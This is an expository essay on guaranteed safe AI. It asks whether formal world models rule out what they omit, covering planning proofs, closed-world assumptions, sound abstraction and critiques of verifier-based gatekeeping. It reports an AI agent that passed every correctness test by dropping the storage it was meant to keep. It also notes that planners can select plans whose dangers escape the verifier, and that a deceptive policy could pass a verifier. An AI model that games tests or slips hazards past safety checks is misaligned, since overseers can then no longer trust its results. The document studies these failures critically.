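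Line 2 uses the frame rule, which lets us add a fact to both the starting state and the final state of an action, with the same sign, if neither state mentions it. The description of "load" doesn't mention whether B is clear, so we can add "B clear +" to the states before and after loading. Without line 2, the composition in line 4 would fail, because nothing would show that B is still clear when the robot sets off.

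Hill and colleagues allow the frame rule only for single actions. They consider an action that makes *a* not clear and *b* clear, followed by one that makes *a* clear again. The description of the composed plan goes from "*a* clear" to "*a* clear" and omits *b*. If the frame rule applied to whole plans, one could add "*b* not clear" to both the start and end conditions and prove that *b* is still not clear at the end, although the first action made it clear.

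These proofs mostly state that things have stayed the same. In one test, the proof for a 24-action delivery plan needed 887 rule applications, 838 of which used the frame rule. Agda took 29 seconds to check it. Hill and colleagues attribute the proof's length to their script, which carries every known fact across every action, and expect a better script to produce shorter proofs.

The logic does catch real errors. One standard planning problem includes an action that moves a vehicle between two locations, and its description allows the locations to be the same. If a car "moves" from the museum to the museum, PDDL doesn't specify whether the car ends up there, and planners produce different results. In the proof-carrying logic, the final state would contain one fact marked both + and −, so Agda rejects the plan.

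### Where the logic is closed

To show that their rules are sound, Hill and colleagues had to define what the statements mean. In their semantics, a world is a set of facts, and any fact not in the set is false in that world. This is a closed-world assumption, but a fairly harmless one, because in a complete world every fact has to be either true or false.

A state description is less demanding because it stands for every world that contains its + facts and lacks its − facts. The starting state of the robot's plan doesn't mention whether C is clear, so it covers worlds where C is clear and worlds where it isn't. The proof has to work in all of them, much as a certain answer has to be true in every completion of a database. Hill and colleagues call an unlisted fact "not known" and note that negation as failure doesn't fit this treatment. The planner therefore can't infer "B clear +" from the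 absence of an entry for B, so someone has to assert it.

But the unlisted facts are still limited to those the vocabulary can express. The robot's vocabulary has no word for a worker, so a world in the semantics can reflect a worker's presence only by having a cell that is not clear. The logic also assumes unique names. It tests whether two cells are different by comparing their names, so if "B" and "C" were labels for the same bay, a move from one to the other would pass the test.

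The treatment of change is in the soundness theorem. A handler is a function that carries out actions, taking an action and a world and returning the next world. The theorem is:

If Γ ⊢ {*P*} ⇝ {*Q*} | *f*, then for every world that fits *P* and every well-formed handler, carrying out *f* from that world leads to a world that fits *Q*.

The definition of "well-formed" contains the closed-world assumption. A handler is well-formed if, for every state *P* that fits the current world and includes the action's preconditions, the next world fits *P* overwritten with the action's effects. So the action must have its described effects, and every fact in *P* that the effects don't overwrite must stay as it was. Because *P* can be a complete description of the current world, the definition allows only one next world. This rules out nondeterminism, in which a model lists several possible outcomes.

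In a 2021 sequel, *Actions You Can Handle*, Hill, Komendantskaya and colleagues start plans from a world instead of a state description, and say they use the same closed-world assumption as PDDL. If an action requires "B occupied −", leaving B off the list of occupied cells is enough to satisfy the requirement. Under the 2020 rules, the starting state had to include "B occupied −" explicitly.

### The worker steps in

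Suppose B is clear when the plan starts, and a worker steps into it while the robot is loading the parcel. The world fits the starting state before loading. After loading, a well-formed handler would return a world in which the robot is in A, the parcel is loaded and B is clear, but B is no longer clear in the actual warehouse.

All five lines of the proof remain valid. Line 2 is still a correct use of the frame rule, because the description of "load" doesn't mention B. Agda would still accept the file. But the theorem also assumes that a well-formed handler carries out the actions, and that premise is false here. If the worker had entered B just before the loading began, a different premise would have failed, because the starting world would not have satisfied *P*.

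In the earlier notation for the robot's guarantee, the five lines establish *M* ⊆ *S*, meaning that everything the model allows is acceptable. The two premises, about the handler and the starting world, correspond to *R* ⊆ *M*, meaning that the model allows everything that can really happen. Agda can verify that a simulated handler is well-formed, because the simulation is a program that adds and deletes facts, but it can't verify this for a motor, a floor and the people nearby.

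The certificate guarantees a safe move only if nothing else relevant happens, though it doesn't state that condition. This is a reasonable way to state a theorem, but it becomes dangerous if engineers treat the premise as settled. In the 2021 paper, Hill and colleagues don't check an action's preconditions before executing it, because the proof has already shown that each action is valid. A robot built this way would drive into B without first checking whether the move was still safe.

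The same paper partly addresses the problem by adding more conditions to the handler. In one example, a taxi isn't allowed to start a trip without enough fuel. A planner can't guarantee this in advance because roadworks may cause a detour. A handler could also check a sensor before every move. The paper also suggests running the plan in simulation and then monitoring the real execution for deviations, but some failures show up only later, when monitoring may be too late to help.

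### Planners that leave facts open

Two planning systems from 2026 relax the closed-world assumption. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) describes one that separates what an agent has observed from what a language model has predicted, and treats unobserved facts as unknown rather than false.

The system begins with several candidate plans, each with a list of preconditions. For each precondition that nobody has observed, the language model estimates the probability that it is true and how uncertain that estimate is. If the probability is close to one half or the uncertainty is high, the agent checks the precondition by observation. Otherwise it skips the observation and discards the candidate plans that conflict with the prediction. Before the agent commits to a plan, a verifier checks the preconditions and the goal using only the observed facts and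 what follows from them. Wrong predictions can therefore make the agent discard a good plan, but they play no part in certifying the plan it chooses.

Qu proves a bound on the risk. If *O* is the set of facts that the agent observed after the start, and ε(*p*) is the maximum probability that the recorded value of fact *p* is wrong, then

Pr(the plan is feasible) ≥ 1 − Σ ε(*p*), summing over every *p* in *O*

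With five observations, each wrong at most 1% of the time, the plan is feasible with probability at least 95%. The bound assumes that the initial facts are correct and that the verifier never accepts an infeasible plan when given correct facts. The verifier predicts the outcome by applying each action's listed effects in turn, so its soundness depends partly on the frame assumption. An observation can also go out of date. If the robot saw that B was clear and a worker has since entered, the record is wrong, and ε would have to include the chance of such a change.

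Qu tested the system on ALFWorld, a simulated household with 134 test tasks such as cooling an apple and putting it in the microwave. Its success rate averaged 98.7% across the six types of task, against 98.3% for the best earlier system, which is practically a tie. A more informative comparison is with a version that had no verifier, which failed 9% of the time instead of 2% and had to replan six times instead of three. However, the full system succeeded only 88% of the time before it had learned from earlier failures. It learns partly by correcting the verifier when an observation contradicts one of the verifier's inferences, so the assumption that the verifier is sound may not be true at first.

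The verifier also checks only the preconditions that a language model has listed, so the qualification problem remains. If the model leaves out "no worker is in B", the agent never checks whether a worker is there.

*Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) expands a robot's model of the world when the robot can't reach its goal using the current one. A language model proposes hypotheses about missing objects, their attributes or the effects of actions. Each hypothesis starts as "unknown" and usually comes with a condition for testing it, such as standing in front of the open fridge. The planner includes these tests in its plan and applies ten times the normal penalty to handling an object with an untested hypothesis, which favors testing early. In one demonstration, the initial hypothesis was that a microwave button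 added ten seconds. The robot pressed the button, observed that it added five, and revised the plan.

Xiao and colleagues compared three versions of a standard planner on a real robot in a home, with five tasks and three attempts at each. With only the initial model, the planner never succeeded. When it added the language model's hypotheses to that model as facts, it succeeded in only 4 of 15 attempts. A typical failure was to heat the first burger or put away the first remote control that the robot found, without checking that it was the right one. When the planner treated the hypotheses as unknown and tested them, it succeeded in 14 of 15, so most of the gain on the real robot came from testing. In simulated houses, the same three versions succeeded 0%, 65% and 82% of the time.

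The experiments don't show how the method performs when something unplanned happens. The researchers in effect made the handler well-formed by retrying failed movements until they worked and, if the robot dropped something, resetting the scene by hand to the state the model predicted. They did this to measure planning separately from physical execution.

The method also depends on the task instruction to supply any missing concepts. Given "Serve a heated chicken burger", the language model can propose where the burger is and which appliance heats it. "Take the parcel to B" doesn't mention workers, and the robot can already form a complete plan, so nothing prompts a hypothesis about who might be in B. Xiao and colleagues hope to use failures during execution as another source of concepts. In a kitchen, a failure may only delay the meal, but in the warehouse the robot might acquire the concept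 of a worker by colliding with one.

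## Do formal world models rule out what they leave out?

In planning languages such as PDDL, anything left out of an action's description stays the same. For guaranteed safe AI, Dalrymple and colleagues want richer world models that can include probabilities, continuous quantities such as speed and temperature, and events that the AI system does not cause. Whether such a model rules out a worker's arrival depends on what its designers must include, which Definition 3.1 of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* covers.

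Under that definition, designers may use one world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them. The model must cover all future effects relevant to the specification. But Dalrymple and colleagues also write that it need not be complete, and that how much detail it needs depends on the specification and on what the AI system can do.

Requiring a model to include all relevant effects lets designers leave out trivia, such as the colour of the crates. But the word "all" also makes the requirement a closure assumption, a claim that the list of relevant effects is complete. If the specification is "never enter an occupied cell", everything that can occupy a cell is relevant, including workers, so the definition doesn't allow a model that contains only crates. But the definition doesn't help anyone notice that workers are missing, and an engineer who has forgotten about them will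 sincerely report that the list is complete.

### Accurate but not exact

Nora Ammann, replying to critics of the approach, has explained that a model can be incomplete and still support a proof, because it has to be, in Ammann's terms, accurate but not exact. For example, if a machine's temperature rises from 43 degrees to 44, a model that puts it at exactly 43 becomes wrong, but a model that only puts it below 50 is still right. The second model is enough for the verifier if the specification sets a limit of 60.

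"Incomplete" is a slightly misleading word for this kind of model. The second model leaves open which temperature the machine will have, but its range has to include every temperature the machine can reach. If the machine can reach a temperature outside that range, such as 70 degrees, the guarantee is worthless. An over-approximation therefore leaves open which of its behaviours will happen, but makes the closure assumption that no others can. This reconciles the two statements in the paper.

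The simplest way to build an over-approximation is to make the model nondeterministic. The warehouse robot's designers could drop the rule that only the robot's moves change which cells are occupied, and let any cell become occupied or clear at any moment. They would not have to predict who walks where or how often, but the verifier would have to prove the plan safe under every possible sequence of these changes. The move from A to B would fail verification, because B might become occupied just before the robot arrives. To get a certificate, the designers would have to add something that keeps B clear, such as a gate that locks while the robot crosses, and model that too.

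There is also a middle course between a single forecast and total agnosticism. In an earlier outline of what became the ARIA programme, *A list of core AI safety problems*, Dalrymple proposed models that use sets of probability distributions. The outline concedes that nobody will know enough about the world to "prove" that an unlucky coincidence won't cause a catastrophe, and it aims for guaranteed bounds on the probability instead. Suppose the robot's designers can show that the chance of a worker entering the next cell during a move is somewhere between 0 and 1%, whatever happened before. The verifier takes the worst value in the range, so over *n* moves

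Pr(collision) ≤ 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If the specification tolerates a 2% risk, a plan with two moves passes at 1.99%, and a plan with three moves fails at 2.97%. If the designers can't defend any figure, the range runs from 0 to 100%, which is plain nondeterminism again. No plan that includes a move then passes.

A reader of the outline objected that no verifier could examine every state of a realistic world, so it would have to group states together and lose precision. Dalrymple replied that the bounds can still be sound, even for a model with infinitely many states, but may be too loose to justify the AI system's plan. In that case nobody releases the plan, and the project fails without hurting anyone. This is a good answer about loose bounds, but a behaviour missing from the model can make the calculated risk too low, and the gatekeeper then releases a plan it should have stopped.

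### Sound abstraction

The paper's strictest standard for a simplified model is that it should be a "sound abstraction" of a more detailed one. The term comes from program analysis. Let α be the translation that takes a detailed state of the world and returns the model's description of it. For the robot, α might take the position of every object in centimetres and return a list of occupied cells. The model is a sound abstraction if it has a counterpart for every real step. In symbols, whenever the world can go from state *s* to state *s*′ while the system performs action *a*,

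*s* →ᵃ *s*′ implies α(*s*) →ᵃ α(*s*′)

where the arrow on the right is a step that the model allows. If the robot sometimes skids past B and ends up in C, the model must allow a "move to B" to end in C. The model must also allow every real starting state, in translation. Applying the condition one step at a time then shows that every real course of events has a counterpart in *M*, the set of behaviours the model allows:

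α(*R*) ⊆ *M*

This is the earlier premise *R* ⊆ *M* with the translation written out. Once the verifier has shown that *M* ⊆ *S*, we can conclude that α(*R*) ⊆ *S*, meaning that the translation of every real behaviour is acceptable.

That is not quite what a worker wants to know. The translation must also not hide any harm, so for every real behaviour *r*,

α(*r*) ∈ *S* implies that *r* itself is acceptable

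Suppose the cells are two metres wide, the robot is one metre wide, and α reports only the cell that contains the robot's centre. When the centre is 30 centimetres short of the boundary with B, the robot already sticks out 20 centimetres into B. It can hit a worker there while the model still represents it as safely in A. The designers can easily fix this by having α report every cell the robot touches, because the model already includes terms for everything involved.

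### Three events in the warehouse

Suppose a forklift carries crate 1 from C to B. The model has names for the crate and both cells, so it can express "crate 1 is in B". But the designers have included a rule that crates never move, so no behaviour in *M* leads to that description. This is the closed-world assumption applied to causes of change, as in Reiter's successor-state axioms, and it makes α(*R*) ⊆ *M* false. Mistakes like this are comparatively easy to find, since an auditor can read the rule and ask whether anything could move a crate. The designers can then fix the model by adding a step in which a crate moves.

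Suppose a worker steps into B, and the model allows any cell to become occupied at any moment. The model doesn't represent workers, but it covers this event because it only needs to represent that B becomes occupied. It would also cover a dog or a fallen pallet. The designers don't have to think of every cause, as long as each one shows up in a variable they have included. A formal world model can therefore be open-world about causes even though its set of behaviours is fixed, which is an advantage over a list of permitted causes.

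For the remaining case, suppose that cell B is on a raised platform with people working underneath. B is clear and stays clear, but when the robot drives in, the platform gives way under its weight and the robot falls on someone. The model represents which cells are occupied, but not weight, floors or what is below them. In translation, the robot moved from A into a clear cell, which *M* allows and *S* accepts. So α(*R*) ⊆ *M* and *M* ⊆ *S* are both true, even though a person is injured. The safety argument fails at the inference from "acceptable in translation" to "acceptable".

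Over-approximation doesn't help here because it can only add behaviours that the model's vocabulary can express. Even if the designers added all of them, none would include a fall unless someone had first thought to add floors to the vocabulary.

Definition 3.1 excludes models that omit relevant effects, but it makes relevance depend on the specification. If the specification is "never enter an occupied cell", a weak floor isn't relevant, and the model meets the definition. If the specification is "nobody gets hurt", the floor is relevant, but the designers can't write that specification in this vocabulary. They can always make the definition easier to satisfy by narrowing the specification, but the guarantee then becomes less useful.

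Another idea is to add a catch-all event, "something else goes wrong", which can happen at any time and may hurt people. If the specification forbids harm, no plan can then meet it, not even standing still. The designers would have to exclude the event again or limit its probability, and it's unclear where they would get that limit.

Let *U* be the set of all behaviours that the vocabulary can express, *M* the set that the world model allows, and *S* the set that the specification permits. If the specification forbids anything in *U*, then *S* is smaller than *U*, so a perfectly open-world model, with *M* = *U*, can't satisfy *M* ⊆ *S*. Every nontrivial safety proof therefore needs a world model that rules out some behaviour the vocabulary can describe.

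### What each level of world model closes

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world model from level 0 to level 5, with stronger assurance at the higher levels. Each level except the last treats a different list of possibilities as complete.

| Level | What serves as the world model | What it closes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing explicit; assumptions about the world are implicit in the training data and the AI system | Nobody can tell, because nobody has written the assumptions down |
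| 1 | A trained simulator that people can't read | The futures: only those that the simulator can produce |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested on whether it gives enough credence to models that people have proposed | The hypotheses: only causal models that the generator can produce |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The variables and the causal links between them |
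| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics | The laws, and the physical set-ups to which they apply |
| 5 | No particular model, because the guarantee holds in every possible world | Nothing about the world |

The closure is easiest to see at Level 3. A causal model is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another stands for a direct influence. A missing arrow is a claim that there is no such influence, so people read the diagram under the closed-world assumption. Such models usually include random noise to stand for minor causes that nobody has listed, which allows for some omissions. But the noise only affects variables already in the diagram, and the modeller has to choose how large it can be.

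At level 4, a derivation from physics replaces the experts' judgement. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists sound abstractions of physical laws among promising research directions, but describes them as challenging to construct.

Level 5 avoids the problem but rules out most claims about outcomes, because they aren't true in every possible world. "The program never commands a speed above one metre per second" can be true in every possible world because it is about the program's outputs, but "The robot never hits anyone" is false in worlds where people run into the robot.

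A higher-level model is not always more open. For example, a level 1 simulator trained on video of busy warehouses could generate workers, while a level 3 model written by experts who forgot about workers could not. The higher levels mainly give people better ways to find what is missing.

### Has the problem only moved?

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the software-testing library Hypothesis, said of the three-part design that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Its proponents still have to convince everyone else that the world model matches the real world closely enough. Hatfield-Dodds would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means listing the things people worry about and asking why each would or wouldn't happen.

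The earlier notation makes this charge quite precise. The goal is to show *R* ⊆ *S*, and the proof replaces this with *R* ⊆ *M* and *M* ⊆ *S*. The weakest model for which the verifier can succeed is *M* = *S*, which allows exactly the acceptable behaviours. The proof of *M* ⊆ *S* is then trivial, and the remaining premise, *R* ⊆ *M*, is the same as the original goal. A stronger model makes the remaining premise stronger too. So the proof never reduces what one has to assume about the world, and can only replace one assumption with another that is easier to check.

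A reader of the paper raised a similar worry on a web forum, writing that if the guarantee assumes a world model and nobody knows what happens when the world deviates from it, "then we have a problem". The reader would have preferred something like a guarantee from learning theory, which holds for any data distribution that stays the same between training and use.

In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) study software written by AI agents and call the difference between the modelled and the real environment the "model gap". They argue that reasoning inside a model can't show that the gap is closed, because that question is about what the model omits. Expanding the model raises the same question about the expanded model, and a formal specification of the world doesn't help, since it is just another model. The world also keeps changing, so a model that was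 adequate last year may not be adequate now.

They also give a reason to expect trouble in practice. In one of their cases, an AI agent was asked to speed up a program that stores values for its users. It made the program about six times faster, and the result passed every correctness test. But the program no longer stored the values. It regenerated them on the fly, which works only if the values follow a predictable pattern, an assumption built into the tests. The agent's search had found a solution that a human programmer would probably have rejected as absurd.

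This matters for a gatekeeper because a planner that searches thousands of plans for one that passes verification selects for plans whose dangers are not in the model. If the direct route fails because workers might be on it, and the model leaves out the weak platform, the planner will choose a route over the platform.

*Epistemic Traps* (2026) makes a related criticism of Dalrymple and colleagues by name. If an agent's whole class of world models is wrong, its policy can pass the verifier and still be catastrophic. For example, if an agent underestimates the risk that people will detect deception, a deceptive policy could be optimal according to its beliefs. The general point is correct, but the example fits guaranteed safe AI less well, because the verifier in that approach uses a model that people are supposed to audit. The agent's mistaken beliefs therefore don't decide whether the policy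 passes. They would matter more at levels 1 and 2, where a machine learns the model.

### The replies

Joar Skalse, another of the paper's co-authors, answered the forum question by pointing out that "world model" is a broad term. The learning-theory guarantee that the reader preferred also depends on a very simple model, the assumption that the data come from the same distribution in training and in use. Useful safety specifications would need far more detailed models that include some physics and perhaps human behaviour, though Skalse would rather avoid modelling human behaviour. Skalse expects such models to be hard to build, but no harder than the problems in other areas of AI safety, such as working out what happens inside a neural network. Cryptography and aircraft control have useful guarantees even though their models aren't entirely accurate.

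Ammann's main reply is that every strategy for making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world that could be wrong, and that in guaranteed safe AI, people at least write the assumptions down, argue about them and improve them. Skalse and Ammann add that people can monitor the system as it runs and switch to a safe mode if the observations stop fitting the model.

The reply about assumptions seems right as far as it goes. It also applies to Hatfield-Dodds's alternative, since a list of threats is as likely to omit the weak platform as a world model is. Even if a proof only exchanges some assumptions for others, the exchange can be very favourable. To check *R* ⊆ *S* directly, people would have to judge every plan by its consequences. The claims in a world model are smaller and more general, such as "this gate stays locked while the light is red". Engineers can test a claim like that a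 thousand times and reuse it in every proof about the building.

But this defence works only for claims that are in the model. Nobody can test a claim about floors if the model doesn't contain one. Making assumptions explicit helps a great deal with the forklift, where the model contains a false rule, but hardly at all with the platform.

Ammann's examples show the same limit. One is a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind, which learned to play in a simulator. The contact between the soft rubber and the ball was the hardest part to simulate, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The robot beat most human players, but Ammann acknowledges that nobody has certified how far the springs can differ from real rubber. The robot's success therefore doesn't show that the simulator is a sound abstraction.

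The other example is about viruses. Hatfield-Dodds had mocked the idea that a DNA synthesis machine could prove its products safe for humans, saying this would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Ammann replies that predicting an illness exactly would be hopeless, but that one could prove the weaker claim that a virus can't infect people. The proof would compare every protein the virus encodes with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether any pair could let the virus in. If none could, the virus would be safe. The method would also reject some useful gene therapies because it is an over-approximation.

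The proposal is clever, but it depends on a closed list of ways into a cell. The method is conservative about routes on the list but doesn't protect against any others. For example, influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a comparison that covered only proteins might miss them.

Steve Omohundro gave a different answer to the same criticism. He wrote that his paper with Tegmark never proposed that a machine should work out which DNA is safe. A biosafety board or similar body would approve a list of sequences, and the machine would make only those. This is also a closed-world rule, but it forbids anything that isn't listed. An omission then only delays a researcher, though the board still has to be right about the sequences it approves.

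Hatfield-Dodds was not persuaded, and in the written exchange that followed called it "risible" to claim that sound and useful over-approximations are feasible, and asked for a demonstration. Hatfield-Dodds also complained that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that the world needs it. Hatfield-Dodds thought monitoring was an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really had a guarantee. This last remark is too strong, because a conditional guarantee gives people a good reason to monitor its conditions, but the complaint about domains is harder to answer.

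### Where the approach fits

Ammann says the approach suits domains that are scientifically well understood and not dominated by chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann concedes that it is less suitable when safety depends on what individual people do, unless there are so many of them that their behaviour averages out. Ammann also doesn't consider it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for a formal specification of safety.

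By this standard, a warehouse with one worker is a borderline case, because the law of large numbers doesn't help predict where one person will step next. Designers can still handle this with nondeterminism, by modeling the worker as possibly being anywhere and installing a gate. This approach is much less useful for an AI system that talks to people. A commenter asked Ammann to sketch a sound over-approximation of human psychology. Predicting the listener is only part of the difficulty, because even if the model allowed any reaction to an argument, designers would still have to define which reactions count as harm.

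Ammann also limits the approach to AI systems that are not capable enough to discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. This is a closure assumption about the AI system itself. The model lists the ways an action can affect the world, and a system that found another way could act outside the list while every proof remained valid. Stating this limit openly is sensible, but people would have to judge when an AI system has passed it, because the verifier can't.

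Krentsel and colleagues identify a setting in which the model gap closes. If the only requirement for an 8-bit adder is that it returns (*x* + *y*) mod 256, a model can contain all 65,536 input pairs and the fixed rules of Boolean logic, leaving out nothing relevant. But the certificate covers only that property. Timing, power consumption and the effects of heat would each require extending the model, and each extension could have gaps of its own.

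### An obligation without a certificate

Within the proof, a formal world model *M* does rule out what it leaves out. The verifier checks only the behaviours in *M*, regardless of whether a missing behaviour can't happen or somebody forgot to include it.

Reiter's rule automatically treats a missing database entry as false, and the omission is not an error. Under Dalrymple and colleagues' Definition 3.1, however, a model is faulty if it leaves out an effect that matters to the specification. They state openly that the people who build the model are responsible for including every such effect.

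The weakness is that no certificate covers the obligation α(*R*) ⊆ *M*, except perhaps at level 4, and even there only relative to the chosen physics. The AI system has to supply a proof that *M* ⊆ *S*, which the gatekeeper checks line by line, but this check does not distinguish a model that experts have audited for years from one that somebody wrote yesterday. The obligation is also easy to overlook, as in the paper's own sketch of a household robot, whose world model contains no humans.

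### What a model has to contain

Several works from 2026 try to specify in more detail what belongs in a world model. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of 163 works on learned models, distinguishes information sufficient for a task from information sufficient for safety. A model that predicts only how well the task will go may treat two situations as identical even when they differ in which action is safe. The robot's delivery time is the same whether or not people are working under the platform, so training a model to predict deliveries does not require it to track them.

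Wang and colleagues also propose testing whether an error matters by comparing the model with a reference model and checking whether any safety-relevant decision changes, such as which plans count as feasible or which ranks as safest. Getting the colour of a crate wrong would change no such decision, but leaving out the worker would change the verdict on the move to B. The test is a good way to decide which details a model can omit, but it can't reveal something that both models lack.

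In *AI and World Models*, Worden (2026) argues that most proposals are too narrow because they model only the physical world. An AI system's actions also affect what people believe and how they treat each other, so a model meant to veto harmful actions has to cover the social and mental world too. Worden says this is difficult because theories of society don't have clear limits. Physicists know that Newton's mechanics works at speeds far below that of light, but nobody can say as precisely where a theory in economics or psychology stops working. This is worse for a safety proof than ordinary inaccuracy, because the designers can't state the conditions under which their over-approximation holds.

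Dalrymple's earlier outline instead keeps the model largely agnostic about human decisions, partly because a detailed model of how people respond to language would help an AI system manipulate them. The two positions are closer than they appear. Worden accepts that a model of people would have to allow a wide range of outcomes and would therefore block more actions. A model that is agnostic about what people will do still needs terms to describe what can happen to them.

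In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, Delgrange (2026) describes an agent that delivers packages in a warehouse with workers and other robots, much like the example in this report. The agent has trained mostly in the main corridor and discovers a shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the agent has rarely been there and has never seen the forklifts that use it. In Delgrange's proposal, the system tracks how reliable its model is in each region, and the verifier marks the shortcut as uncertified. This applies the open-world assumption to places by treating a lack of data as "unknown" instead of "safe".

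Delgrange also draws on a method that keeps every model in a set consistent with the data so far, and accepts a new policy only if it is an improvement under all of them. Certain answers follow the same logic, with databases in place of models. The paper is a research agenda, so it has no results yet for the combined system. Delgrange also accepts that no model can anticipate every new configuration of an open world. Counting visits can also make the data look more complete than they are. If the agent has crossed the main corridor a thousand times, but only at night, the corridor will look well covered even though the agent has no data from the day shift.

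*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* proposes handing the open questions to a separate safety filter. The world model passes the filter its predictions, along with their uncertainty and any unconfirmed premises. The filter checks, among other things, how fresh the observations are and whether a backup action is available, and then accepts, changes or rejects the action. For the move to B, the robot's filter might receive a message that B was clear four seconds ago and that nobody has confirmed the gate is locked. It could then hold the robot in A until someone confirms that it is.

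## Can the laws of physics supply a complete model?

People decide what goes into a world model, so they can forget to include the weak platform or the worker. Physics already has a description of matter that covers both. If designers could derive their model from that description, as in level 4 of Dalrymple and colleagues' ranking, they might not leave anything out.

Omohundro has defended this idea at length. In *Request for areas of confusion about AI safety and formal physics*, a message to a mailing list, Omohundro (2024) complained of widespread misunderstanding about how fundamental physics supports engineering models, and promised a document to clear it up. The mathematician Jobst Heitzig replied the same day that one can only prove things about a formal model, and that since all models are wrong to some extent, it was unclear what a guarantee would guarantee. In other discussions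 that summer, Omohundro answered such doubts by saying that we now have a complete formal understanding of the fundamental laws of physics.

### What physicists know

Omohundro supports this by citing Carroll (2021), who argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* that physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday life. Those laws, called the "Core Theory", combine the Standard Model of particle physics with Einstein's account of gravity, except where gravity is extremely strong. The claim doesn't extend to black holes, dark matter or the early universe.

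Unlike Newton's theory of gravity, which gave no hint of where it would fail, the Core Theory is an effective field theory, so it specifies the range of energies in which it applies. Experimenters have tested it up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts per particle. Chemical reactions involve a few electronvolts per particle, and Carroll sets a generous upper limit of 10⁹ for everyday life.

Undiscovered particles or forces might still exist. But a particle that noticeably affected ordinary matter could also be created by colliding ordinary particles, and physicists have looked for such particles without finding any. A new force that reached further than a tenth of a millimetre would have to be weaker than gravity, which is negligible between objects the size of people. A shorter-range force could be stronger than gravity, but electromagnetism would swamp it.

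This closure assumption has unusually good support because physicists have looked for what might be missing. Carroll still doesn't call the argument a proof, and lists some loopholes, such as forces that depend on the overall arrangement of an object's particles. Carroll also says the list is not exhaustive.

The argument is also relevant to Ammann's exception for AI systems that can discover and exploit new physical principles. According to Carroll, the last discovery in fundamental physics with a technological use was arguably the pion, in 1947. Any undiscovered particles probably either require an enormous accelerator to produce or hardly interact with matter. A warehouse robot is therefore unlikely to find an unknown force to exploit, though it could use a known one in an unforeseen way, such as by driving onto a platform that can't support its weight.

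Dalrymple and colleagues cite Carroll too. They would have the safety specification require the system to stay within the conditions where physical theories are known to be accurate. A robot can easily meet this requirement.

### Laws without facts

A model written in the language of particles could express the collapse of the platform, because floors and people are made of particles. It would not have the gap in vocabulary that made the platform so hard to handle. But physical laws only determine how one state leads to the next, not which state the warehouse is in now. The Core Theory, for example, is compatible with both an empty cell B and a worker standing in it. Physical laws therefore close the list of causes of change but leave the lists of facts and objects open.

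The laws also do not separate the warehouse from its surroundings. Under relativity, no influence can travel faster than light, so anything within three million kilometres, including the Moon, could in principle interfere with a ten-second move. In practice, designers would rely on a fence or a sensor, and the proof would need a premise about it.

In a 2024 critique of these proposals, Andrew Dickson describes missing data about the starting state as one of their main obstacles. Dickson cites a project in which Google scientists mapped about one millionth of a human brain. The map took up 1.4 petabytes, so a whole brain at the same resolution would fill 1.4 billion one-terabyte drives. Ammann replies that only exact predictions need complete data. A model can leave the starting state partly open, as it can with a machine's temperature. That is correct, but if the possible starting states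 include one with a worker about to enter B, the move to B cannot be certified. Somebody has to justify excluding that state on grounds other than the laws of physics.

Dalrymple and colleagues concede in a footnote that "even a perfect model of physical dynamics is insufficient for safety". Their example is whether a molecule is toxic to humans, which presumably depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Peanuts, for instance, are food for most people but can kill a few, although the same physical laws apply to everyone. Dalrymple and colleagues propose inferring such facts from data and allowing conservatively for the remaining uncertainty, including uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. Dickson objects that the paper offers no solution. This is slightly unfair, since inference from data is a method, but Dalrymple and colleagues don't explain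 in the footnote how anyone would know that the data covered every relevant kind of person.

The specification has a similar problem, because "harm" is not a term of physics. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, uses information theory to argue that any specification of an ambiguous concept like harm must be incomplete. Young instead proposes enforcing safety bounds physically, so that they hold whatever state the software is in.

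### From particles to bridges

Dickson also argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of symbolic rules. Carroll's paper is a strong reply for fundamental physics, but not for chemistry or biology. Carroll says it would be "ludicrous" to claim that anyone has the correct theory of the higher levels.

In principle, chemistry follows from the Core Theory, but the calculations are far too large to carry out. One participant in the debate looked up how large a nucleus physicists could compute directly from the theory of quarks and put the limit at about two protons or neutrons, while an oxygen nucleus has sixteen. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the "immense computational complexity" and suggest building the model in layers, much as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms. If each layer is a sound abstraction of the one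 below, then the top layer is a sound abstraction of the bottom one.

Omohundro thinks engineers already have most of these layers. Bridge builders use equations and tables of material properties, and they know under what conditions these apply. Someone could translate their design rules into the language of a proof checker. "This bridge follows the rules" would then be a theorem, and a buyer could check its proof without trusting the designer.

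A sceptical reader answered that most of the layers aren't derived from the layers below. A person who knew quantum field theory but had never seen ice could not work out how water freezes under pressure. Scientists fill such gaps with measurements made at the higher level. The resulting models can be extremely reliable, but their soundness is then supported by experiments instead of a proof, and only under the conditions tested.

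The same reader pointed out that design rules work for people who want the bridge to stand. A saboteur could follow every rule and search for a weakness they don't cover. An AI planner could do the same without malice, as with the route over the weak platform. Omohundro agrees that today's engineering standards would not withstand powerful adversaries, and sees this as a reason for more formal proof.

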